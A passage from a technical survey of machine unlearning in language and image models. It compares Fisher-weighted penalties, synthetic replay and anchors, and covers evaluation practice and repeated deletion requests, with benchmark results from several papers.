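SOUL, an earlier method, uses a diagonal estimate of curvature. K-FADE came much closer than the other methods to the retrained model on the forgotten authors, although the comparison uses one run per method, which McKinney and colleagues chose for having the highest product of forget quality and utility. K-FADE still did considerable damage. Its answers about retained authors had an overlap of only 0.52 with the correct answers, compared with 0.98 for the retrained model, even though the Fisher information came from exactly the right data. Its answers about forgotten authors could also be incoherent, and one was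 mostly an author's first name repeated.

### Which parts of K-FADE matter

McKinney and colleagues compared estimates of G on Phi-1.5, a smaller language model, again removing a tenth of TOFU's authors. K-FAC and EK-FAC performed about equally well, and both reached a given forget quality while changing the retained outputs much less than a diagonal estimate did. The diagonal estimate eventually reached a high forget quality, but with a substantial loss of utility. As in the two-weight example, interactions between weights seem to matter a great deal.

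This is indirect evidence against standard EWC, which also uses only the diagonal. But the experiment tested single Gauss–Newton steps, while an EWC penalty acts over many steps, during which the gradient of the forget loss can change direction. The disadvantage may therefore be larger or smaller for EWC.

Adding the forget set to the data used for G generally made the updates change more of what the model should keep. This is probably because G then penalises changes in directions that matter for forgetting, which pushes the update into other directions that retained abilities depend on. The result is evidence against using the forget set as the only source of Fisher information, and suggests filtering the target knowledge out of public text or model samples before computing G.

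Using fewer retain examples saved time with only a small loss of specificity. Fitting EK-FAC on the full retain set took about as long as repeating the fine-tuning without the forgotten authors, while fitting it on 900 examples took about as long as running SimNPO. McKinney and colleagues also fitted EK-FAC on models with up to 14 billion weights, and the time grew roughly in proportion to model size. For someone using public text, computing time is probably less of an obstacle than finding text that represents the right abilities.

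### Comparing importance on both sets

Other methods compute the Fisher information on both the forget set and the retain set, then use the difference to decide where to make changes. *SUV* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to stop Llama 3.1 8B from reproducing passages from 500 well-known books. The method first finds the passages the model has memorised and has the model write a different continuation for each. It then uses DPO to train the model to prefer the new continuations.

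SUV calculates how much more each weight matters for the memorised passages than for general instructions:

$$\Delta F_i = \max\left(F_i^{\text{forget}} - F_i^{\text{retain}},\ \varepsilon\right)$$

where ε is a small positive constant. The penalty on a change d_i in that weight is

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{d_i^2}{\Delta F_i^2}\right)$$

The penalty lets weights that matter mainly for the books move easily, but rises steeply for the others. Because of the logarithm, though, it protects weights less than EWC does when they move far from their original values. Its pull back towards the original value is strongest when d_i equals ΔF_i and weakens as d_i grows further, whereas EWC's pull keeps growing.

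The retain data consists of 2,048 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. SUV needs this proxy but not Llama's original training data. A second protection, gradient projection, removes the part of each update that would directly increase the loss on the same examples.

An ablation suggests that either protection is enough on its own. MMLU accuracy after training on all 500 books was 54.9% with DPO alone, 65.0% with gradient projection added and 64.9% with the Fisher penalty added. SUV with both during training scored 65.3%, and the original model scored 65.4%. The Fisher penalty clearly helps when it is the only protection, but adds very little to gradient projection. Xu and colleagues did not compare it with a plain anchor, so its benefit may come from limiting weight changes in general.

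Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, compare the two sets in a single calculation. Task arithmetic takes a model from before fine-tuning, trains a copy on the forget set alone and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the model to be unlearned. Their method, PerTA, multiplies each entry of that change by

$$w_i = \frac{g_{F,i}^2}{g_{F,i}^2 + g_{R,i}^2}$$

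where g_F and g_R are the gradients on the forget and retain sets. This needs retain examples and the model from before fine-tuning, as well as the forget set. As written, the formula squares the gradient of the average loss, so it is an extreme case of the batch approximation that van de Ven describes.

On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over three TOFU tasks, PerTA raised utility from 0.495 to 0.562. It also doubled the model's score for reproducing answers about retained authors, from 0.207 to 0.414, though a retrained model scored 0.748. Weights based on absolute gradients instead of squared ones gave a similar utility of 0.556 and better forget quality. The comparison between forget and retain data therefore seems to matter more than the Fisher formula.

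Cai and colleagues also found that using a fifth of the examples gave results comparable to using the full set. This could help someone who has recovered a small part of the original retain data. It is less reassuring for someone who has to use public text, because the study's smaller samples still came from the true retain set.

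## Replaying synthetic data

Synthetic replay trains the model on the forget set alongside generated text that stands in for the missing retain set. This restores the usual two-part loss, with one part for forgetting and one for retention, and works with any forget loss. Replay checks the model's outputs throughout the run, whereas a Fisher-weighted penalty relies on an initial estimate of which weights matter, which becomes less accurate as the weights move.

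### Choosing, generating and filtering the text

The prompts determine which abilities replay protects. The simplest prompt is only the marker that opens a document. A pretrained model then generates text that roughly follows the distribution of its training data, so rare material seldom appears. If one document in 10,000 exercises some ability, a replay set of 4,000 documents has a 67% chance of containing no example of it.

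Prompting for particular abilities avoids this problem, but only for the abilities somebody lists. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (2024) shows the model a few example questions with answers and has it write a new one. Reordering the examples and sampling repeatedly adds variety. The method then refines the answers and selects which ones to rehearse. The examples can come from the earlier training data, but someone without it can write them by hand.

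Work on generating forget sets offers other ways to get varied text. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to divide a field into ten subfields. For each subfield, the model lists 20 points at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, then writes five short chapters on every point, for a total of 4,000 chapters. The same method could produce replay text for a list of subjects to keep. *Reveal and Release* (Xie, Teng et al., 2025) automates the search for prompts, scoring each one by how relevant its output is to the target and how much that output differs from the text already collected. Only the second score is easy to reuse for replay, because the material to keep has no single subject.

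Some of the prompts should cover topics close to the one being removed. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) compared a model's answers before and after unlearning and found that they changed most on retain examples whose internal representations were closest to the forget set, so its method samples those examples more often. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) found that a diverse retain set was crucial for balancing forgetting and utility. Someone removing knowledge of dangerous viruses would therefore want replay text on harmless virology as well as on unrelated subjects.

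The original model has to generate the synthetic data, either before unlearning starts or later from a frozen copy. A model that unlearning has already damaged generates degraded text, and training on that text would reinforce the damage.

Some synthetic samples will contain the target knowledge, and training on them would teach it back to the model. Searching for names is an easy way to find these samples, but it misses paraphrases. The filter can also be too strict. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes how unlearned models misbehave on harmless questions that contain words from the forget set. Replay cannot correct this behavior if the filter deletes every passage containing the word "virus", so some harmless uses of the target's vocabulary should stay.

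The replay set may not need to be large. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) notes that even a small share of replay in the training data reduces forgetting effectively. *RA$^2$* (2026), an unlearning study that uses WikiText as its retain set, cut the set from 500 examples to 25 while keeping the total number of times examples were shown in training the same. The final MMLU score was 56.0% with 25 examples, 52.9% with 250 and 56.6% with 500, so the differences look more like noise than an effect of size. But MMLU tests broad knowledge, and 25 passages can't represent many specialised abilities.

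### Cross-entropy or KL

Either of the usual retain losses can go on replay text: the ordinary training loss, cross-entropy, or the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. When the original model wrote the text, the two are closely related. With p₀ for the original model and p_θ for the current one,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_0}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) + \text{constant}$$

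so both losses have the same gradient on average, as Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, point out. They differ in noise. At a single position, the KL gradient on the raw scores is p_θ − p₀, which is zero at the start. Cross-entropy replaces p₀ with a one for the sampled word and zeros elsewhere. If two words are equally likely, its gradient is (−0.5, 0.5) or (0.5, −0.5), depending on which word the sample contains. These cancel over many samples, but a small batch pushes the model in a random direction even when nothing needs correcting.

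When the text comes from any other source, cross-entropy trains the model to imitate it, including its style and mistakes, whereas KL only trains the model to keep its original predictions on that text. KL takes more computation because the original model has to supply a full distribution for every word.

### Selective Amnesia

*Selective Amnesia* (Heng and Soh, 2023) combines replay with EWC to remove concepts from image generators. It needs no training data, only the name of the concept to remove and the trained model, which produces an image x for a class or prompt c.

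Heng and Soh start from the same application of Bayes' rule as Panda and colleagues, which gives an expression for the probability of the weights given only the retained data. An EWC penalty keeps the weights plausible given all the data, and Heng and Soh compute its Fisher values on images from the model itself. In early experiments with this penalty alone, the model gradually lost its ability to generate the other classes. They therefore averaged the first expression with a second one for the same probability. This adds a term for training on generated images of the retained classes.

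Their second problem was that the generators they study cannot compute log p(x | c) exactly, only a lower bound on it. Pushing down a lower bound does not necessarily lower the quantity above it. When they tried this on a model of handwritten digits, it still drew zeros and drew the other digits badly. They solved this by training the model to produce something else for the unwanted concept, such as random noise. With q for the distribution of these replacement images, the objective to maximise is

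$$\mathbb{E}_{c \in \text{forget},\; x \sim q}\left[\log p_\theta(x \mid c)\right] \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{c \in \text{retain},\; x \sim p_0}\left[\log p_\theta(x \mid c)\right]$$

where the lower bound replaces each log-probability in practice. Raising a lower bound is safe, because the true value can never be below it. Heng and Soh also prove that if the model learns q perfectly, the average log-probability of the forgotten images falls by KL(p‖q), where p is their true distribution. A replacement that differs more from the original concept therefore produces more forgetting.

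The ablation removed airplanes from a model of CIFAR-10, replacing them with random noise. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. FID and recall, a measure of variety, are computed on the nine remaining classes. The last column shows how strongly a classifier still recognises an airplane when the model is prompted for one.

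| Model | FID | Recall | Airplane probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.67 | 0.788 | 0.979 |
| Trained only on the other nine classes | 9.46 | 0.783 | – |
| Replay and Fisher term, λ = 10 | 9.08 | 0.767 | 0.156 |
| Replay and Fisher term, λ = 100 | 8.33 | 0.758 | 0.235 |
| Replay and weak Fisher term, λ = 1 | 19.3 | 0.770 | 0.700 |
| Fisher term without replay, λ = 10 | 126 | 0.268 | 0.737 |

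Removing replay did far more damage than weakening the Fisher term. Stronger forgetting cannot explain the damage, because the airplanes were still largely recognisable without replay. The ablation does not include replay with no penalty or with a plain anchor, so it is unclear how much the Fisher weighting contributed beyond restraining the weights in general.

The full method had a slightly better FID than the original but produced less varied images, which Heng and Soh interpret as slight overfitting. On STL10, another image set with ten classes, recall fell from 0.796 to 0.713 and FID rose from 14.5 to 18.0. They suspect that 5,000 replay images were too few.

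They also applied the method to Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Training it to draw "a middle aged man" when asked for Brad Pitt lowered a face detector's average score for the actor from 0.606 to 0.075. Images of other celebrities with similar attributes also changed slightly. Nudity was harder to remove because many prompts produce it without naming it.

These results are all on images, and the ten-class experiments avoid the hardest part of replay, which is finding prompts that cover everything the model should keep. With only nine classes to keep, the class labels are a complete list of prompts, but no such list exists for a language model.

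### What each source requires

Replay data can come from several places, and some of them depend on the original data more than the word "synthetic" suggests.

| Source | Needed besides the model and forget set | Works without retain data? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | Computing time, and prompts for specific abilities | Yes |
| Another model's text | The subject and format of the missing data | Yes, if the rest of the method does too |
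| Public text | A guess at which text represents the abilities to keep | Yes |
| Adversarial versions of forget examples | Nothing | Yes |
| Samples in embedding space | Usually statistics from the original training data | Only once those statistics exist |

A method can also draw its retention signal from the forget text, as SHRED (Hu et al.) does, but then it has no examples of other subjects.

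### The model's own text

The closest language-model counterpart to Selective Amnesia's replay comes from fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues first trained a very small model on four tasks in sequence: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1,000. Without replay, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. When they froze a copy of the model before each new task and added samples from that copy to the training data, the forgetting disappeared.

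They then compared replaying generated text with replaying real data, using a 205-million-parameter model pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematics. A KL penalty on the model's own samples preserved its predictions on the pre-training text about as well as the same penalty on real pre-training data, and cross-entropy was only slightly worse. Low-rank adapters without replay learned less mathematics than full fine-tuning and forgot more.

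Replay also worked on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, whose training data is not public. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured forgetting on MMLU and two tests of commonsense and science. Replay with KL almost completely prevented forgetting, whether the text came from Llama or from the training data of another open model, OLMo 3. Replaying the OLMo text with cross-entropy caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this loss forced the model to learn an entirely new distribution. This is a good reason to prefer KL for forget-only unlearning whenever the replay text doesn't come from the model being trained.

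Replay is easier in fine-tuning than in unlearning for two reasons. The fine-tuning loss falls as the model learns the new task, so the updates shrink, whereas gradient ascent makes its largest updates after the knowledge is gone. Replay with a bounded forget loss should behave more like the fine-tuning experiments. Fine-tuning also requires no filter, because the model doesn't need to forget anything in the old data.

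Unlearning may be easier in another respect, because it adds little new information and capacity should therefore be less of a constraint. Marek and colleagues found that replay couldn't prevent forgetting in a model with no spare capacity. A six-million-parameter model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could not learn Spanish without losing some English, while one trained on 20 tokens per parameter could.

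Training a model on its own text can change it even without a forget set. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) reports that training on unprompted samples reduced verbatim recall of the training data and improved general ability. Its explanation is that the samples reinforce broad patterns, which compete with memorised passages for capacity. An experiment that combines replay with a forget loss therefore needs a replay-only baseline to show how much of the forgetting the replay caused. A KL loss should be less prone to this effect because its gradient is zero until the model drifts from the original.

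Unlearning research has often used language models to write the forget set rather than the retain set. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) has the target model write the forget text, so that the text matches the model's knowledge. For the retain set, Zhu and colleagues use WikiText, and Xie and colleagues argue that retain data is usually available from public collections.

Xu, Du and colleagues' results give some indication of how well a model's own text represents its knowledge. They used RMU to remove WMDP's hazardous subjects from Llama 3 8B. With the self-generated text, biology accuracy fell from 71.1% to 26.5% and MMLU from 63.8% to 62.7%. With the official forget documents, biology fell to 28.4% and MMLU to 59.1%. On cybersecurity, the official documents worked slightly better, lowering accuracy to 26.3% rather than 28.6%. They attribute this to the model's weaker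 knowledge of the subject. This weakness may matter less for replay, since a model that knows little about a subject has less knowledge of it to preserve.

### Another model's text and public text

In GUARD, GPT-4's substitute retain set helps to decide how strongly to unlearn each forget example. For forget example i, Niu and colleagues compute

$$a_i = \bar{g}_R \cdot g_i, \qquad \omega_i \propto e^{-a_i/\tau}$$

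where g_i is the example's gradient, ḡ_R is the average gradient on the retain set, and τ controls how unequal the weights ω_i are. Examples whose removal would do the most damage to retained knowledge get the smallest weights. The table shows results on TOFU after removing a tenth of the authors from Llama 2 7B using NPO. The scores measure text overlap with the correct answers.

| Data used to set the weights | Retained authors | Forgotten authors |
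|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 35.2 |
| GPT-4's invented authors | 86.1 | 34.9 |
| A fifth of the real retain set | 87.2 | 34.6 |
| The whole retain set | 89.3 | 33.8 |

The synthetic authors provided about 70% of the improvement available from the real retain set, with almost the same amount of forgetting. But this is a much easier task than replay, because the weights depend on the retain data only through one average gradient, and the unlearning itself still ran on the original data.

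Gradient ascent has no retain loss, so it better shows what the weighting can do on its own. Even with weights from the real retain set, overlap on the retained authors rose only from 0.2 to 22.4, compared with 98.6 before unlearning. Synthetic weights would probably do no better. Reweighting changes the balance between the forget examples, but every update still pushes down the likelihood of some of them. Replay adds its own gradients, which can directly oppose the damage.

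Public text is easier to get than generated text and contains no errors from a generator. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that replaying open web text was very effective at limiting forgetting in fine-tuned models, even though the text differed from their original training data. Adding a KL penalty helped, and the approach worked with low-rank adapters.

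The effect of a mismatch depends partly on the unlearning method. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) tested several methods with retain data from only one subject, either language science or social science. In the social science results, accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points with the paper's own method, about 15 with most others and 20 with one.

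### Adversarial examples and artificial embeddings

In *Learning to Unlearn*, Cha, Cho and colleagues (2023) make replay data for image classifiers from the forget set itself. They alter each forget image slightly until the original model assigns it to a different, randomly chosen class. During unlearning, they train the model to keep assigning the altered images to those classes. This works because the alterations contain features the model associates with the new class, so the altered images carry information about classes that may be missing from the forget set. Ren, Rammohan and colleagues later used the same idea for speech.

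Cha and colleagues also tested adding a penalty on changes to weights that matter little for the forget images. This penalty resembles the inverse weighting in the previous section's example. The table shows accuracy on test images after the model learned to misclassify the forget images.

| Dataset | Images removed | Original | Gradient ascent | Adversarial examples | With weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
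| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 92.6 | 15.9 | 65.1 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 92.6 | 6.5 | 36.7 | 45.4 |
| ImageNet | 16 | 76.0 | 56.7 | 70.4 | 70.8 |
| ImageNet | 256 | 76.0 | 0.5 | 38.3 | 56.5 |

Every method lowered accuracy on the forget images to below 4%, so the comparison is fair. Adversarial examples clearly helped and required no retain data, but losses were still large when the forget set was large. The method is also hard to transfer to language models. A small change to an image can make a classifier predict any class on its fixed list, but a language model's other abilities don't correspond to a list of alternative labels for the forget text.

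DISCERN replays synthetic embeddings, the model's internal vectors, instead of images. PASS, an earlier continual learning method, modeled each class as a round Gaussian centered on its average embedding. Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues found that this shape was wrong for vision transformers, whose embeddings lie close to the surface of a sphere and cluster around one direction per class. DISCERN therefore uses statistical tests to choose among five kinds of distribution for each class, including two on a sphere. If every candidate fails the tests, it chooses by checking them against held-out data.

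The benefit appeared mainly when classes were removed one after another. On one transformer, DISCERN scored 0.797 on a combined measure of forgetting and retention after 20 successive removals. The method that did best when removing the classes all at once fell from 0.918 to 0.048 when removing them in sequence. For a single removal, DISCERN was competitive but not consistently better.

An artificial embedding enters the network after the layers that would normally produce it, so its loss gives those layers no gradient. Replaying it directly therefore protects only the final classifier. Language models are also harder to handle because they have no short list of classes to fit distributions to.

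### Abilities that replay misses

Replay text can preserve one ability but not another. Zhu and colleagues used RMU to remove cybersecurity knowledge from Mistral 7B, with CTFTime as the forget set and WikiText as the retain set. MMLU accuracy barely changed, from 59.6% to 59.7%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, fell from 50.2% to 4.5%. This happened even though they had considered mathematics performance when choosing the best settings.

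With WMDP's cybersecurity documents as the forget set and WikiText still as the retain text, the mathematics score fell only to 48.2%. WikiText was therefore adequate for this forget set but badly inadequate for another. An encyclopedia contains few worked solutions, and the replay loss did not directly penalise losing the ability to write them.

Chat models have a similar gap. Marek and colleagues note that instruction-tuned models may be unable to write realistic user messages, because their training usually scores only the replies. Given just the opening marker, Llama instead wrote text resembling its pre-training data, such as the start of a medical trial report, a discussion of Cinderella and some Python code. Such text helps preserve general knowledge, but it contains few conversations and probably very few refusals. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuned models lose most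 in the abilities they gained from post-training, and unprompted replay may protect those abilities least.

A broader mixture of replay data can reduce the problem. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model built on Nemotron 3 Super and trained with three kinds of replay data: generated examples of conversation and instruction following, generated reasoning, and part of the original post-training data. The third kind was available because Nemotron's developers had published it. Unlearning without retain data would have to rely on the first two, with a separate set of prompts for each behaviour to be preserved.

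### Leakage and copied habits

Replay can restore the target knowledge even when no sample contains it. Suppose the original model gives "Karachi" a probability of 0.90 after "The author was born in", but a replay sample continues with "Lahore". A filter that searches for "Karachi" keeps the sample. The KL loss then trains the model to give "Karachi" a probability of 0.90 again, because it uses the original model's whole distribution at that position as the target. Cross-entropy would train it towards "Lahore" instead. A developer using KL can prevent this by removing the target words from the original model's distributions before training, as SHRED does on forget text.

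An outside generator may also know the material being removed. If the goal is to forget the Harry Potter books, asking it for fantasy fiction could easily produce text close to them. Niu and colleagues avoided this problem on TOFU, where their synthetic set shared almost no content with the forget set.

Even without leakage, training with cross-entropy on another model's text can replace the original model's tendencies with the generator's. A model trained on thousands of GPT-4 answers may adopt their length, phrasing and factual errors. Under the retraining goal, these changes move the model away from the reference model, which was never trained on those answers, even if they raise benchmark scores. A KL loss against the original model largely avoids this problem, but it preserves the original model's mistakes.

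Self-generated text can be narrow too. People often sample at a low temperature, which favours the most likely words and makes the text more fluent but less varied. Training on these samples with cross-entropy makes the model's predictions sharper than they were, because the samples don't follow the original model's distribution. Training with KL on the same text preserves the original probabilities at each word, but covers only the kinds of passage that were sampled. Sampling at the model's own probabilities avoids the sharpening, and more varied prompts help broaden the coverage.

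## Choosing a method, for one removal and for many

Anchors, Fisher-weighted penalties and replay can all limit collateral damage, but researchers have tested them on different models, with different forget losses and at different degrees of forgetting. Comparing scores across papers is therefore a poor way to choose a method.

### What a fair comparison requires

Suppose a model correctly answers 70% of questions on the target subject and 60% of general questions. The table shows invented results for two unlearning methods, each at a gentle and a strong setting.

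| Method | Setting | Target accuracy | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gentle | 50 | 58 |
| B | Strong | 30 | 54 |
| A | Strong | 30 | 52 |
| B | Gentle | 50 | 58.5 |

B does less damage than A at both levels of target accuracy. A looks better in the first two rows, where it keeps four more points of general accuracy, only because it has forgotten less. The numbers follow the quadratic rule, under which twice the forgetting does four times the damage.

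Matched forgetting avoids this mistake by running each method at several strengths and comparing general ability at the same target score. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) does this for a model that reads images and text, comparing its own retain-free method, PAVA, with NPO at nearly equal forgetting. PAVA scored higher on all three measures of retention, including 75.1 against 62.1 on one of them. Gradient ascent forgot more but scored 39.3 on that measure.

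If methods aren't matched on how much they forget, equal retention scores can mislead. In *RapidUn* (2025), gradient ascent and a Fisher-based method left models with the same perplexity on clean text, 45.5, but the unwanted behaviour still appeared 25% of the time after gradient ascent and 83% of the time after the Fisher-based method. Matching isn't always possible, because some methods never reach the chosen level of forgetting. Singh and colleagues could not get RMU below 12% on their forgotten history questions, so its good retention there can't be compared at the same level of forgetting with that of methods that reached zero.

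The methods should also use the same forget loss. Bounded losses reduce damage on their own, so testing replay with NPO against an anchor with gradient ascent would mostly compare the losses.

A fair comparison also requires tuning each method with the same effort. Chew and colleagues found that most benchmarks train every method with one shared configuration, and that a single such protocol could support opposite conclusions about which method was better. Without tuning, many methods damaged the knowledge to be kept about as much as the knowledge to be forgotten. After a separate search for each method, the best ones were clearly selective, and the simple Gradient Difference method had the best overall balance. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) attributes a substantial part of the resources that unlearning takes in practice to repeated tuning, and tries to reduce them by interpolating between models'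 weights instead of training new models.

Forget-only unlearning can also end up using retain data during tuning without anyone noticing. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) recommends choosing settings by the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a utility score, and avoiding measures that require a retrained model. This is sensible in general, but TOFU's usual utility score includes questions about the retained authors. Hu and colleagues trained SHRED without retain data, but they report every method at the point in its runs with the best trade-off between forgetting and utility, which can only be found by measuring utility.

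A general benchmark is only a partial substitute for the retain set. In *RA²*, reducing the number of reference points from 5,000 to 512 hardly changed the MMLU score but lowered a score for abilities close to the forgotten subject from 41.8% to 37.0%. A stricter protocol would tune on the forget set and on public or generated text, and use the true retain set only once, for the final score.

### What separate experiments can settle

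No published experiment seems to compare anchoring, Fisher weighting (EWC) and synthetic replay on one language model under these conditions, but the quadratic account does suggest how to rank them. For a small change d in the weights, all three penalties have the form ½d′Md. For a plain anchor, M penalizes changes to all weights equally. For EWC, M is the diagonal of the Fisher matrix G, and for KL replay it is approximately the whole of G, computed on the replayed text. If that text represents the abilities to be kept, replay should do the least damage. The plain anchor doesn't depend on any text, which is an advantage when the replayed text is unrepresentative.

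Two ablations are consistent with this order. K-FADE did better with interactions between weights than with a diagonal estimate, and removing replay hurt Selective Amnesia more than weakening its Fisher term did. These results support including interactions in K-FADE and replay in Selective Amnesia. But K-FADE's ablation used real retain data and Selective Amnesia's used images, so neither shows how the methods would rank against each other with generated text.

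The missing experiment would not need much compute. Researchers would train versions of one open model with the same bounded forget loss, adding a plain anchor to the first, a diagonal Fisher penalty to the second and KL replay to the third. They would compute the Fisher values from the same generated text they use for replay, so that those two versions differ only in how they use the text. They would give each version the same number of tuning runs and compare all three at two or three levels of forgetting.

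### A first choice for each degree of access

Until somebody runs that experiment, the choice depends mostly on what data is available. The table is ordered from least access to most. Its evidence ratings are judgements about unlearning in language models.

| Access | First choice | Data needed | Extra memory | Extra compute | Main failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of queries only | Filter such as CURaTE | Forget requests | One vector per request | A similarity search per query | Knowledge stays in the model | Moderate |
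| Weights, for specific facts | SHRED | Forget set | Stored predictions on the forget set | One pass by the original model | Abilities absent from the forget text | Moderate, mostly one team |
| Weights, for a whole subject | CALIBURN | Forget set | Little | Little | Loss of general knowledge | Weak, one team |
| Weights and time to generate text | Bounded loss with KL replay | Prompts and a filter | Original model or its stored predictions | Generation and extra training | Abilities that no prompt covers | Weak, but good in fine-tuning |
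| Suitable public text | K-FADE | Text near the target and general text | Large curvature factors | A new estimate of G at each step | Text that represents the wrong abilities | Moderate |
| Fisher values from the publisher | Bounded loss with EWC | One value per weight | Original weights and Fisher values | Little | Ignored interactions between weights | Weak |
| A sample of real retain data | Bounded loss with a retain loss | Retain examples | Little, or the original model for KL | Extra training | Abilities missing from the sample | Strong |

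K-FADE's memory needs are easy to underestimate because K-FAC stores d² + m² numbers for a weight matrix with d rows and m columns. A 4,096 by 14,336 matrix, the size used in Mistral 7B's feed-forward layers, has 59 million weights, but its K-FAC factors have 222 million entries. McKinney and colleagues nevertheless ran their WMDP experiment on a single H100 GPU, changing only four layers.

With real retain examples, either of the usual retain losses, the ordinary training loss or KL, is reasonable. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) searched over both on TOFU, and the search consistently selected the ordinary training loss. If the retain text comes from another source, KL remains the safer choice.

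Combining methods makes most sense when they fail in different ways. KL replay doesn't protect an ability that its text never exercises, but a weak plain anchor can help because it resists weight changes in every direction, including those that affect that ability. The anchor also adds little overhead. Combining two protections that use the same text helps less, which may be why SUV's Fisher penalty added so little to gradient projection. Any extra penalty can also slow forgetting, so a combination needs the same matched comparison as a single method.

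### When requests keep coming

A company that honours deletion requests will have to unlearn repeatedly. Let d₁ to dₙ be the changes in the weights from n requests. If G stays roughly constant, the total damage is

$$\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_i^\top G\, d_i \;+\; \sum_{i<j} d_i^\top G\, d_j$$

The first sum adds up the separate damages, and the second comes from overlap between the updates. Suppose each of 100 requests alone would raise the KL divergence by 0.001. If the updates don't overlap, the total is 0.1. If they all point the same way, it is 10, although the approximation would probably fail before then. Updates for requests about similar material are the most likely to overlap. Even the relatively stable SHRED lost 0.08 of TOFU utility over three rounds, compared with about 0.15 for NPO and RMU.

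The choice of anchor also matters when removals are repeated. An anchor fixed at the original weights pulls against every earlier removal, and the pull grows as the model moves away from those weights. Moving the anchor to the latest weights after each request eliminates this pull, but also removes any pressure to repair damage from earlier removals.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Gradient-based Framework for Task-agnostic Continual Learning-Unlearning*, use the moving reference, which is the current model. Their system alternates between learning and unlearning, so returning to the original weights would also erase new skills. At each step, they look for the update that best meets the current request while only slightly changing the current model's outputs on the remaining data. They estimate this change from a buffer of stored examples. A method with access only to the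 data being forgotten would have to use generated examples instead.

A compromise with KL replay is to keep the original model as the reference but delete the target words of every request so far from its predictions, so that the reference has no accumulated damage. Another option is to restart from the original weights each time and remove everything requested so far. This avoids building on a damaged model, but the developer must keep the original model and all the forget sets, which the people making the requests may object to.

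Ordinary fine-tuning between requests can undo unlearning as well. McKinney and colleagues responded by adding the earlier change in weights to the fine-tuned model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

This often restored the forgetting, and it takes very little compute because it requires only addition. K-FADE's updates transferred better than those of other methods.

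### Three hundred requests in FIT

*FIT to Forget* reports the longest of these tests on language models. Its benchmark, PCH, contains 600 synthetic examples generated by GPT-4o, divided equally among personal information, copyrighted text and harmful content. The researchers randomly split the examples into forget and retain sets, then sent up to 300 removal requests one after another.

Their method, FIT, handles each request in three stages:

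1. It drops passages that closely resemble earlier requests, unless leaving a passage out would noticeably change the loss. This exception protects sentences that differ only in a name.
2. It measures how strongly the loss reacts to small changes in the request's word vectors. Requests with a weak reaction get random labels, an aggressive method, while those with a moderate reaction get NPO and those with a strong one get NPO with a KL retain loss.
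3. It switches off each layer in turn to see how much the loss changes, then updates only the 25% of layers with the largest effect.

The two main scores measure how closely the model matches one trained on the retain set alone, on the forget examples and on the retain examples. A score of 1 is a perfect match. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K measured at the end:

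| Method | Retain set | Forget match, 60 requests | Forget match, 300 | Retain match, 300 | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only model | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0 | 58.8 |
| Gradient ascent | No | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO | No | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 58.4 | 50.8 |
| NPO with KL | Yes | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 61.2 | 53.0 |
| FIT | For some requests | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 65.6 | 57.0 |

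FIT clearly did best, but it handles the requests most likely to cause damage with a variant that uses retain data, so it isn't a forget-only method. Without this choice of algorithm, its retain match after 300 requests was 0.07 and its GSM8K score was 14.1, although MMLU was still 62.4. FIT also protected mathematical ability less well on the larger Qwen3 14B, where its GSM8K score was 74.3, compared with 84.8 for the retain-only model.

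Despite its bounded loss, NPO had a retain match close to zero after a long sequence of removals, even though its MMLU score had fallen by less than eight points. The forget match is harder to interpret because forgetting too much and forgetting too little both lower it. FIT's fall from 0.90 to 0.73 therefore shows that the model moved away from the reference, but not in which direction.

### Losing the ability to forget

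Repeated removal may fail even when general ability looks stable. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two such failures in image classifiers. In forward failure, each new removal works less well than the last. In backward failure, the model recovers classes or examples it had already forgotten, without seeing them again.

The explanation starts from a linear model with squared loss. Without a retain set, each step of gradient ascent multiplies part of the weights by I + M, where M depends on the features of the current forget set. If many forget sets share a group of directions, and each step stretches every vector there by at least a fraction ρ, then that part of the weights grows by a factor of at least (1 + ρ)ⁿ after n requests. With ρ = 0.05 and 60 requests, that factor is almost 19. A retain loss can offset the growth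 where retained examples use the same directions. A plain anchor can also stop it if the anchor is stronger than the curvature of the forget loss, but it tends to reverse earlier removals.

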